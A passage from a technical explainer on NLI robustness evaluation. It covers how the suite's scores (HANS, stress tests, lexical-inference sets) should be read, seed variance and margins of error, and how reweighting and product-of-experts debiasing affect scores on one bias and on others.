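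| Word overlap (ST-WO) | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3 |
| Negation (ST-NE) | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4 |
| Length mismatch (ST-LM) | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | 48.0–63.7 |
| Spelling errors (ST-SE) | Two neighbouring letters swapped, or one letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, in a random word of the hypothesis | 51.1–68.3 |

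The name "word overlap" can mislead, because the words added to the hypothesis reduce its overlap with the premise. If all six words of a hypothesis occur in the premise and none of the four added words does, the overlap falls from 100% to 60%. ST-WO therefore detects models that stop answering "entailment" because the overlap has fallen, whereas HANS detects models that answer "entailment" because it is high.

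*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) describes the suite's ST column as an aggregate of the four tests. The spelling test, ST-SE, would make up a quarter of the score if the four accuracies were averaged, but about half if all the items were pooled, because it has about 31,000 items and each of the others has about 9,800.

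### Do the stress tests reveal shortcuts or unfamiliar input?

People don't normally end sentences with "and false is not true." A model may fail on a test item with this ending because it follows a shortcut or because it has never seen anything similar.

People can cope with the odd wording. Annotators agreed with the original label on 91% of the word-overlap items and 85% of the length-mismatch items they checked, which Naik and colleagues considered similar to agreement on ordinary MNLI. The models' failures therefore show a real weakness, though not necessarily the one each test is named after.

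The negation test shows this most clearly. A model that treats *not* as a sign of contradiction should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when the word is added. Naik and colleagues found no such increase. Instead, the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often, as they did on the word-overlap test, where false "neutral" answers rose from 34.7% to 86.3% of InferSent's errors.

Comparing the two tests gives a rough estimate of how much negation matters. For five of the six models, adding "and true is true" lowered accuracy more than subsequently changing it to "and false is not true" did. InferSent, for example, fell from 70.3% to 50.0% with the first phrase and to 46.8% with the second, so most of its loss was not due to negation. The false "neutral" answers could come from reduced overlap or from the strangeness of the added phrase.

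In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019; a different Liu from the suite's) trained models on a few examples from each stress test to see whether their accuracy recovered. With only 100 examples, ESIM closed more than 90% of the performance gap on word overlap and negation without losing much accuracy on ordinary MNLI. They concluded that these tests probably exposed gaps in the training data rather than an inability to understand the sentences.

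The same treatment helped little with spelling and length mismatch, and they took this as a sign of a weakness in the models themselves. This is less convincing for length mismatch, because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points to begin with.

A quick recovery can also be superficial. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple network after adding a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" attached. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. But it scored only 49.0% when they used "green is not red" as the tautology instead, because it had learned to ignore one particular phrase rather than irrelevant statements in general.

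The omitted numerical test had a similar problem. ESIM closed the entire gap after 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell substantially. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules could solve more than 80% of the items. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral.

### Scoring a three-label model on two labels

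IS-SD, LI-TS and LI-LI each have only two labels, but the models predict one of three. Liu and colleagues take the model's most probable label and convert it where necessary. For IS-SD, "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "non-entailment", and for LI-TS, "entailment" and "neutral" both count as "non-contradiction". LI-LI has no conversion, so "neutral" is always wrong.

Suppose a model assigns 0.25 to entailment, 0.40 to neutral and 0.35 to contradiction. Its answer is "neutral", which has a different result on each test:

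| Test | Correct label of the item | "Neutral" counts as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-SD | Non-entailment | Non-entailment | Right |
| LI-TS | Non-contradiction | Non-contradiction | Right |
| LI-LI | Contradiction | Neutral | Wrong |

On the LI-LI item, the model would have been right if it had only had to choose between entailment and contradiction.

The conversion applies to the model's chosen label and does not add up probabilities. If a model assigns 0.40 to entailment, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction on the same IS-SD item, its answer is "entailment" and counts as wrong, even though the other two labels total 0.60.

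The three tests consequently have very different floors. These are the approximate scores of programs that always give the same answer, given that about a third of MNLI's items are contradictions:

| Constant answer | IS-SD (%) | LI-TS (%) | LI-LI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 50 | 67 | 10 |
| Neutral | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 50 | 33 | 90 |

### How the suite classifies its test sets

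Liu and colleagues classify each test set by where the misleading clue is, how researchers built the set, and what it tests:

| Test set | Location of the clue | Construction | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD, PI-SP | Hypothesis alone | Selecting existing items | Reliance on word statistics |
| IS-SD (HANS) | Both sentences | Modifying the sentence pair | Reliance on syntactic patterns |
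| IS-CS | Both sentences | Selecting existing items | Reliance on word statistics |
| LI-LI | Both sentences | Modifying one sentence | Word meaning |
| LI-TS | Both sentences | Swapping the sentences | First-order logic |
| ST-WO, ST-NE, ST-LM | Both sentences | Modifying one sentence | Resistance to distraction |
| ST-SE | Both sentences | Modifying one sentence | Resistance to noise |

Some of these categories are debatable. The table places the negation test's clue in both sentences, but Liu and colleagues also describe the test as targeting negative words in the hypothesis, as PI-SP does. LI-TS is classed as a test of logic, but it mainly removes the crowd workers' clues from the hypothesis position. Although LI-LI is meant to test word meaning, a model that can recognize the antonyms can still fail if it gives more weight to the other words the sentences share.

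## What do the suite's scores measure?

In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained ten models on MNLI and tested them on the suite. Four were older networks: InferSent, InferSent with ELMo (pretrained word representations that reflect the surrounding words), Decomposable Attention and ESIM. The other six were the base (smaller) and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained network. Each score is the median of three training runs.

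| Model | MNLI | Average | PI-CD | PI-SP | IS-SD | IS-CS | LI-LI | LI-TS | ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 70.5 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 55.3 | 53.9 | 33.5 | 43.6 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| InferSent + ELMo | 72.5 | 52.8 | 48.6 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 | 72.4 | 52.7 |
| Decomposable Attention | 70.3 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 35.7 | 62.7 | 74.3 | 53.0 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 60.1 | 55.1 | 66.3 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 63.2 | 79.6 | 53.8 |
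| BERT-base | 83.5 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 85.7 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 67.3 |
| XLNet-base | 86.6 | 75.9 | 73.1 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| XLNet-large | 89.3 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 80.9 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 66.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 92.4 | 88.6 | 73.4 |

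All ten models are long out of date, but the table is still the starting point for reading later results on the suite.

RoBERTa-large averaged nine points more than BERT-base, although nobody had tried to debias either model. It scored higher in every column, by between 5.3 points (PI-SP) and 16.2 points (IS-SD). Size and pretraining both contributed. BERT-large averaged 3.3 points more than BERT-base, and RoBERTa-base averaged 5.4 points more. A debiasing method that adds two or three points to BERT-base therefore raises the average less than switching to a better model does.

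The suite average also follows ordinary accuracy very closely. It ranks the best seven models in the same order as MNLI, and the correlation across all ten is 0.99. For models that differ this much in strength, the average adds little information to an ordinary test score. The separate columns are more informative. For example, adding ELMo to InferSent raised the average by only 1.1 points, but it raised the IS-CS score by 8.6 points and lowered the LI-LI score by 5.1.

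### The same score can mean different things

A program that always answers "not contradiction" would score between 64.8% and 70.4% on LI-TS, depending on the share of contradictions. The most frequent label covers 35.2% of the examples, so contradictions make up at most that share. The other two labels together cover at most 70.4%, so contradictions make up at least 29.6%.

InferSent's 70.5% is barely better than that. BERT-base's 82.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a model could get 83% by classifying every non-contradiction correctly and recognizing only half of the contradictions.

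BERT-base scored almost the same on IS-SD (63.8%) and ST (63.5%). One way to compare such scores is to ask how far each one lies between the chance level and a perfect score:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance)

IS-SD has two equally common labels, so chance accuracy is 50%, and BERT-base's accuracy is 28% of the way from chance to 100%. ST has three labels, so chance is about 33%, and BERT-base's accuracy is 45% of the way from chance to 100%.

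LI-LI is harder to interpret, because always answering "contradiction" would score 89.6%. Eight of the ten models did no better, and RoBERTa-base got exactly 89.6%. RoBERTa-base may still have learned something, since a model that relied on word overlap would score only about 10%. But a model that recognizes antonyms and one that answers "contradiction" too readily could get the same total. Accuracy on each label would help tell them apart. Glockner and colleagues, who built most of LI-LI, warned that too many of their items are contradictions for them to serve as a main test of NLI. LI-LI makes up a seventh of the suite's average.

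If the labels in the remaining columns are roughly balanced, a program that always answers "contradiction" would average about 44% on the whole suite. InferSent's 51.7% is only about eight points higher.

### How much could the choice of items matter?

PI-SP has 371 items. A different set of 371, selected in the same way, would have given somewhat different scores. For a model that gets a proportion p of n items right, the standard error is

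√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 75% on 371 examples, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4.4 points in either direction. BERT-base's margin is 3.7 points on IS-CS, 1.5 on PI-CD and less than one on LI-TS.

PI-SP is the only column on which RoBERTa-base beat RoBERTa-large, by 80.9% to 79.2%. The difference is about six items, too few to suggest that the larger model relies more on surface patterns. Yet the suite average weights all columns equally, so one PI-SP item counts as much as 81 HANS items.

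If two models took different tests of this size, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 6.2 points. But the models take the same test, and an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. A paired comparison makes use of this by looking only at the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first model alone is right on b items and the second alone on c, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is approximately

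√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose b, the number of items only the first model gets right, is 25, and c, the number only the second gets right, is 15. The first model leads by ten items, or 2.7 points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. That margin is about half what it would be if the models were tested on separate sets of items, but the lead is still too small to rule out chance.

In a paired comparison, the margin shrinks as the two models agree more often. McCoy and colleagues found that pairs of their 100 BERT models gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI items on average. Agreement is probably lower on PI-SP, whose items are harder. Published tables usually contain only total scores, so readers can't make a paired comparison unless the researchers also release each model's answers.

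### Unfamiliar data as well as misleading clues

Because PI-CD comes from SNLI, an MNLI-trained model could score low on it because it relies on clues in the hypothesis, or only because it was not trained on photo captions. Liu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-base on each dataset separately, which helps to distinguish these two explanations.

| Training data | All of SNLI's test set | PI-CD | All of MNLI mismatched | PI-SP |
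|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI alone | 91.3 | 82.2 | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| MNLI alone | 84.2 | 76.6 | 87.4 | 80.9 |

The MNLI-trained model scores 5.6 points lower than the SNLI-trained model on PI-CD. It scores 7.1 points lower on SNLI's whole test set, so the change of dataset is enough to explain its lower PI-CD score. Its accuracy drops 7.6 points from the whole test set to PI-CD, while the SNLI-trained model's drops 9.1.

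The result is different on PI-SP, where the SNLI-trained model is 16.5 points behind, compared with 7.5 points on the whole MNLI set. Unfamiliar data therefore seem to account for less than half of the PI-SP gap. The rest may come from clues that the two datasets share, such as negation. Many of these clues are stronger in SNLI, so a model trained on it may rely on them more.

The SNLI-trained model scored higher than the MNLI-trained model on only two test sets, PI-CD and LI-LI, which are the two that come wholly or mainly from SNLI. Training on both datasets raised the PI-CD score from 76.6% with MNLI alone to 82.8%, though it removed no clues from the data.

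Differences in training data can cause confusion when papers use different names for the same test items. Many papers call PI-CD "SNLI-hard" and test SNLI-trained models on it. Wu and colleagues report 80.3% on PI-CD for a BERT-base model trained on SNLI and 70.3% for one trained on MNLI. A reader who compares an "SNLI-hard" score from one paper with a "PI-CD" score from another could mistake this ten-point difference for the effect of a debiasing method.

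A test set from a different source does not necessarily reveal shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this for models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by selecting a passage from a text. They ranked the models by how much accuracy each lost on questions that known shortcuts could not solve. They then compared this ranking with the models' ranking by accuracy on other datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

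Ordinary SQuAD accuracy scored 0.70. Two of the outside datasets scored much lower, SearchQA at 0.25 and Natural Questions at 0.09, while some others scored slightly higher. One reason was that models trained on the outside datasets often relied on the same kinds of shortcut, so a shortcut could also give correct answers there.

### Do the columns measure different things?

Liu and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of columns across all 30 training runs (three for each of the ten models). IS-SD correlated more strongly with IS-CS and LI-TS than with the other columns. They suggested that this is because all three columns test clues that involve both sentences and arise in natural text, unlike the tautologies of the stress tests.

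These correlations are hard to interpret because the models differ so much in overall strength. RoBERTa-large scores higher than InferSent in every column, so any two columns will appear related, even if they test unrelated skills. The 30 runs are also not 30 independent observations, since three runs of the same model tend to have similar scores.

Liu and colleagues describe LI-LI and IS-SD, for example, as having a low correlation, but the ten medians in the table give a correlation of 0.84. Among the four older models alone, the correlation is close to −1. The two versions of InferSent do slightly better on IS-SD and much worse on LI-LI than Decomposable Attention and ESIM. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a large difference between old and new models can hide the relationship within each group.

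A better test keeps the model the same and changes only its random seeds, the numbers that determine its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) did this with BERT, varying the seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on MNLI's matched set stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Scores on HANS and the stress tests had small correlations with ordinary MNLI accuracy. Their correlations with one another were also mostly small, except between some tests meant to detect the same tendency. When models are about equally strong overall, a good score on one test is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another, which is a reason to report the scores separately.

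### The same model, trained again

McCoy and colleagues tested 100 BERT models and found that accuracy varied much more from model to model on some parts of HANS than on others. The table gives the lowest, average and highest accuracy for each of the six groups in HANS.

| Rule | Entailment items: lowest / average / highest (%) | Non-entailment items: lowest / average / highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
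| Lexical overlap | 93 / 96 / 98 | 5 / 28 / 55 |
| Subsequence | 98 / 99 / 100 | 1 / 5 / 14 |
| Constituent | 96 / 99 / 100 | 3 / 13 / 24 |

Most of the variation is in the non-entailment items for lexical overlap, which make up a sixth of HANS. A change from 5% to 55% on these items would raise the total HANS score by 8.3 points if nothing else changed.

These differences may reflect two kinds of model. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues divided the 100 models into a group that did fairly well on the lexical-overlap items and a group that ignored word order. The two groups occupied separate "basins", regions of possible weights where training error is low, with higher error in between. If this explains the differences, the median of three runs could depend heavily on whether one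 or two of them happened to end up in the better basin.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, looked for the cause of such variation across many test sets. They trained several models ten times each on SNLI and MNLI combined. BERT-base's scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on MNLI's matched set, 0.40 on PI-CD and 1.51 on HANS.

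This is surprising at first, since HANS has 30,000 items and larger tests are normally more stable. But that holds only if a model's answers to different items vary independently. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 otherwise. The variance of its accuracy over N items is then

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The first term measures how much each answer changes from one training run to the next, and the second measures how much the answers change together. On HANS, the first term alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points. The actual standard deviation is 1.51 points, so nearly all of it comes from answers that change together.

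If a new seed changes a model's answer to all 1,000 items from one HANS template, the total score moves by 3.3 points. Judging by the two standard deviations, the score is about as stable as a score on 130 independent items. The 95% margin of error for 30,000 independent items, about half a point, is therefore far too small for comparing training methods on HANS.

Zhou and colleagues also saved 117 versions of each model during training. Accuracy on SNLI and on the two MNLI sets rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.95, but did not reliably predict accuracy on many of the specialized tests. Researchers normally keep the version that does best on the ordinary development set, and that version may do well or badly on HANS. When they instead chose versions by their accuracy on 80% of HANS and tested them on the rest, BERT-base's average rose from 61.6% to 64.3%. The standard deviation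 across seeds hardly changed (1.57 before, 1.51 after), so choosing versions this way did not remove the differences between seeds.

### Two baselines for BERT-base

Liu et al. and Wu et al. each trained BERT-base on MNLI without debiasing and tested it on the full suite. Wu et al. report the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Column | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Difference |
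|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | 72.2 | 70.3 ± 0.5 | −1.9 |
| PI-SP | 73.9 | 73.7 ± 1.4 | −0.2 |
| IS-SD | 63.8 | 53.5 ± 2.3 | −10.3 |
| IS-CS | 65.4 | 64.8 ± 1.4 | −0.6 |
| LI-LI | 85.6 | 85.5 ± 0.9 | −0.1 |
| LI-TS | 82.6 | 81.6 ± 1.4 | −1.0 |
| ST | 63.5 | 69.2 ± 0.8 | +5.7 |
| Average | 72.4 | 71.2 ± 0.8 | −1.2 |

The averages differ by only 1.2 points because the large differences on IS-SD and ST partly cancel out.

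The gap on IS-SD is more than four times the standard deviation, so random seeds alone probably don't explain it. Other results for BERT-base fall in between. The 100 models of McCoy and colleagues averaged about 57% on HANS, and the ten models of Zhou and colleagues, which were also trained on SNLI, averaged 62.3%. Training settings may partly explain the differences. For instance, Wu and colleagues trained for up to five passes through the data, and McCoy and colleagues for three.

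The difference on ST may partly depend on how each group combined the four stress tests. For Zhou and colleagues' BERT-base accuracies, the plain average of the four tests is 68.4%, but weighting each test by its number of items in the suite gives 71.4%.

Such differences can make a method look better or worse than it is. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of automatically rewriting training examples, and BERT-base scored between 64.3% and 66.5% on ST with these methods. All four scores are above their own baseline of 63.5% but below the 69.2% that Wu and colleagues got with no debiasing. On IS-SD, by contrast, even the lowest of the four scores, 62.4%, is almost nine points above Wu and colleagues' baseline, though it is below Liu and colleagues' own.

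The fairest way to judge a method is to compare it with a baseline that the same researchers trained on the same data with the same settings. The comparison should cover each of the suite's scores separately and use several random seeds.

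## What happens to other biases when one is trained away?

In 2019, three groups of researchers independently proposed nearly the same way of training a model against a known bias. They first train a weak model on only the biased feature, then use its answers to determine how much the main model learns from each training example. The method works fairly well against the bias it targets, but the resulting model can do worse on tests for other biases.

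### Bias-only models

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, call the weak model a bias-only model. Their bias-only model for word overlap is a small linear classifier. Its features are whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, what percentage of them do, and two measures of how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. The classifier only separates entailment from the other two labels, so it gives neutral and contradiction equal probability.

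He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, tried three bias-only models on MNLI, where the majority baseline is 35.4%. A BERT that received only the hypothesis scored 52.5%. A model that added up word vectors and ignored word order scored 66.1%, and one that used hand-picked features such as overlap, negation words and difference in length scored 65.4%.

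Both groups train the bias-only model first and then leave it unchanged. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the bias-only and main models together, but stop the bias-only model's errors from changing any part the two share. In every version, researchers discard the bias-only model after training and test the main model alone. They also have to know the bias in advance, though some later methods don't require this.

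### Reweighting and product of experts

Let b be the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. Instance reweighting multiplies the main model's loss on each example by 1 − b. For a batch of examples with losses lᵢ, the total is

L = Σ (1 − bᵢ) lᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

Suppose an overlap model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and gives each of the other labels 0.05. Two training examples might be:

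- "The nurse and the pilot waved" with "The pilot waved". The label is entailment, so b = 0.9 and the weight is 0.1.
- "The nurse thanked the pilot" with "The pilot thanked the nurse". The label is neutral, so b = 0.05 and the weight is 0.95.

The counterexample counts 9.5 times as much as the easy example. Karimi Mahabadi and her co-authors use a stronger version called debiased focal loss, which sets the weight to (1 − b)^γ. With their usual setting of γ = 2, the easy example has a weight of 0.01 and the counterexample about 0.90, so the counterexample counts about 90 times as much.

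Product of experts combines the two models' answers instead. If p and b now stand for the probabilities that the main model and the bias-only model give to all three labels, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Training minimizes the loss of the combined prediction but changes only the main model.

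On the easy example, the combined prediction already gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 while the main model is still guessing, so there is little left to learn. On the counterexample, the main model has to overcome the bias-only model's mistake. Just to raise the combined probability of "neutral" to 0.5, the main model must give "neutral" a probability of about 0.90, assuming it splits the rest equally between the other labels.

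The methods differ in how strongly each example changes the main model. With the usual loss, the correction to the main model's score for the correct label is proportional to 1 minus the probability of that label. The table shows this correction for a main model that is guessing (one third for each label) and for one that already assigns 0.8 to the correct label and 0.1 to each of the others.

| Example | Main model's probability for the correct label | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
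|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Easy (b = 0.9) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Counterexample (b = 0.05) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Counterexample (b = 0.05) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

Reweighting mostly reduces the influence of easy examples on training. Product of experts does this too, but it also keeps updating the main model on counterexamples long after ordinary training would have nearly stopped.

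Both methods are gentler than deleting every example that the bias-only model gets right. When He et al. deleted those examples, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to between 51.7% and 65.5%, depending on the bias-only model. With product of experts, it stayed between 81.7% and 84.3%.

When training reweights examples to reduce a bias, each example's weight has to depend on the probability the bias-only model gives to the correct label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), which uses a form of reweighting despite its title, instead uses the bias-only model's highest probability for any label. A confidently wrong answer therefore reduces an example's weight as much as a confidently right one. A small network trained this way on SNLI agreed with the bias-only model on 45.0% of items, down from 49.9%, and still made errors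 on negation and numbers.

### When the product over-corrects

Clark and his co-authors justify product of experts with an assumption about probabilities. Divide the information in an example into the biased feature x_b and everything else, x_r. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label c is

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(x_b | c, x_r)

If the two parts are independent once the label is known, x_r drops out of the last factor, and a second use of Bayes' rule gives

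p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(c | x_b) / p(c)

When the labels are balanced, p(c) is the same for every class and makes no difference. The bias-only model supplies p(c | x_b), so the main model does best by learning p(c | x_r), the prediction without the bias.

The assumption fails if something else in the sentence indicates when the bias is reliable. Clark and colleagues created such a case by adding two tokens to each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of the training examples, the first token matched the label 90% of the time, and the second, placed at the end, was "0". In the rest, the first token was random and the second was "1". The bias-only model was given only the first token.

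The main model learned that a "1" meant the bias-only model was probably wrong, and it offset that model's answer in advance. Training against the bias thus produced a bias in the opposite direction. On such items, the main model gave the label matching the first token an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it about 33%.

One remedy is to let the main model control how much the bias-only model counts:

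p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

Here g(x) is a number that the main model learns to calculate for each example. With this change, the average probability was 34.5%, and accuracy on items with random tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. But the model can also learn to set g(x) to zero, which switches off the debiasing. A penalty can prevent this, though Clark and his co-authors had to choose its strength using the test set.

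Reweighting has a different weakness. In another artificial dataset, the added token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one label without indicating which of the other two was right. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so almost all examples received nearly equal weight. Reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while product of experts reached 77.3%.

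### Training against overlap raises HANS scores

Five groups have tested these methods on HANS (the suite's IS-SD) with a BERT-base model trained on MNLI.

| Work | No debiasing (%) | Reweighting (%) | Product of experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.9 | 69.3 (focal loss) | 66.3 |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1 | – | 69.2 |
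| Liu and colleagues | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 54.4 | – | 63.4 |

The third row comes from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020). The gains range from 4.4 to 9.0 points. HANS scores vary a lot between training runs, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in every row.

These groups mostly tested each debiased model on the bias it was meant to correct. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on the whole suite, except that they reported only the length-mismatch part of the stress tests (ST-LM). They used three bias-only models:

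- For word overlap, they reused the predictions of Clark and his co-authors' classifier.
- For clues in the hypothesis, they trained a RoBERTa-base on hypotheses alone.
- For length, they trained a classifier on the lengths of the two sentences, their mean and their difference.

The table gives the results for BERT-base. The average is a simple mean of the seven test scores to its right.

| Training | MNLI | Average | PI-CD | PI-SP | IS-SD | IS-CS | LI-LI | LI-TS | ST-LM |
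|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 83.5 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| Overlap, reweighting | 84.2 | 75.2 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| Overlap, product of experts | 82.8 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 64.2 | 87.8 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Hypothesis, reweighting | 84.3 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| Hypothesis, product of experts | 83.3 | 75.1 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
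| Length, reweighting | 80.3 | 74.2 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 56.9 | 64.9 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Length, product of experts | 80.9 | 74.8 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 66.9 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 |

None of the six models improved the average by more than 0.6 points. Training against one bias mainly raised accuracy on some tests and lowered it on others.

Product of experts against overlap raised IS-SD from 63.8% to 71.0% and LI-LI from 85.6% to 87.8%. Both tests contain many pairs that share most of their words without being entailments, so a model that relies less on overlap should do better on them. PI-SP, which tests for clues in the hypothesis, however, fell from 73.9% to 70.1%. That is about 14 of its 371 items, and by itself it could be chance. But reweighting against overlap lowered PI-SP by a similar amount while raising accuracy on MNLI, so a general loss of accuracy doesn't explain the drop.

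The methods aimed at the hypothesis did little for the tests they were supposed to improve. Reweighting added 0.4 points on PI-CD and 0.8 on PI-SP, and product of experts lowered both. Product of experts produced the largest gain, 3.5 points on IS-CS. Karimi Mahabadi and her co-authors had more success with the same approach on the hard items of mismatched MNLI, raising accuracy from 77.6% to 79.2%.

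Training against length had the largest side effect. With reweighting, the IS-SD score fell from 63.8% to 56.9%. If a model adds up the evidence from several clues, as one theory of shortcuts assumes, weakening the length clue could give overlap more influence.

The fall could be partly due to an unusually high baseline, because 56.9% is an ordinary IS-SD score for BERT-base. McCoy and colleagues got about the same average without any debiasing, and Wu and colleagues got a lower one.

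The other reason is that the length classifier is weak. If its probabilities match its accuracy of 41.3%, they rarely differ much from a third, so most weights should be close to two thirds and training should hardly change. Yet accuracy on MNLI fell by 3.2 points, more than with either of the stronger bias-only models, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

### Evidence from other groups on side effects

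The groups disagree about how training against clues in the hypothesis affects scores on HANS. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a small fall, from 61.9% to 60.4%, which is within the variation of their baseline. He He and her colleagues found a large improvement in F1 score, which combines the share of a class's items that a model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that class. On the non-entailment items for lexical overlap, BERT's F1 score rose from 7.8 to 79.8, although the hypothesis-only model had no information about overlap.

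Part of that rise may come from the training procedure. He et al. trained the debiased BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four. They also report only one score for each model, although scores on these items vary widely with the random seed.

The same experiments show that a fix for overlap bias that helps on one test may not help on another. With the hand-picked features, BERT's F1 score on HANS's non-entailment items rose in all three groups. On the word-overlap stress test, which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, its F1 score for entailment fell from 19.2 to 15.0. A model that no longer answers "entailment" just because overlap is high can still avoid that answer when overlap is low.

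Results on datasets from other sources are mixed as well. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, each of the six single-bias methods lowered the average score on four other NLI test sets, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Karimi Mahabadi and her co-authors trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other datasets. Both of their methods raised accuracy on ten of them, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, and brought no gain on the two MNLI sets. But they adjusted the strength of the debiasing separately for each dataset, using labelled examples from it, which isn't possible for somebody who doesn't know where a model will be used.

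### Three ways to combine the methods

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct all three biases in BERT-base at once:

- Multiplied weights: each example's weight is (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃), with one factor for each bias-only model.
- Summed log-probabilities: product of experts with all three bias-only models, or softmax(log p + log b₁ + log b₂ + log b₃).
- Ensemble: three separate main models, each reweighted against one bias, whose predictions are combined at test time.

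| Test | No debiasing | Multiplied weights | Summed log-probabilities | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| PI-SP | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| IS-SD | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| IS-CS | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| LI-LI | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| LI-TS | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| ST-LM | 82.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Average of the seven | 75.1 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
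| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Training one model against all three biases gave worse average results than ordinary training. On IS-SD, multiplying the three bias weights gave 54.6%, although the overlap weight alone had raised the score to 69.2%. Only the ensemble did better than ordinary training, scoring 72.5% on IS-SD and gaining about two points on average.

Karimi Mahabadi and her co-authors had more success in training a single BERT against two biases, clues in the hypothesis and overlap:

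| Training | Hard items of MNLI mismatched (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Product of experts, hypothesis | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Product of experts, overlap | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Product of experts, both | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| Debiased focal loss, both | 78.4 | 69.1 |

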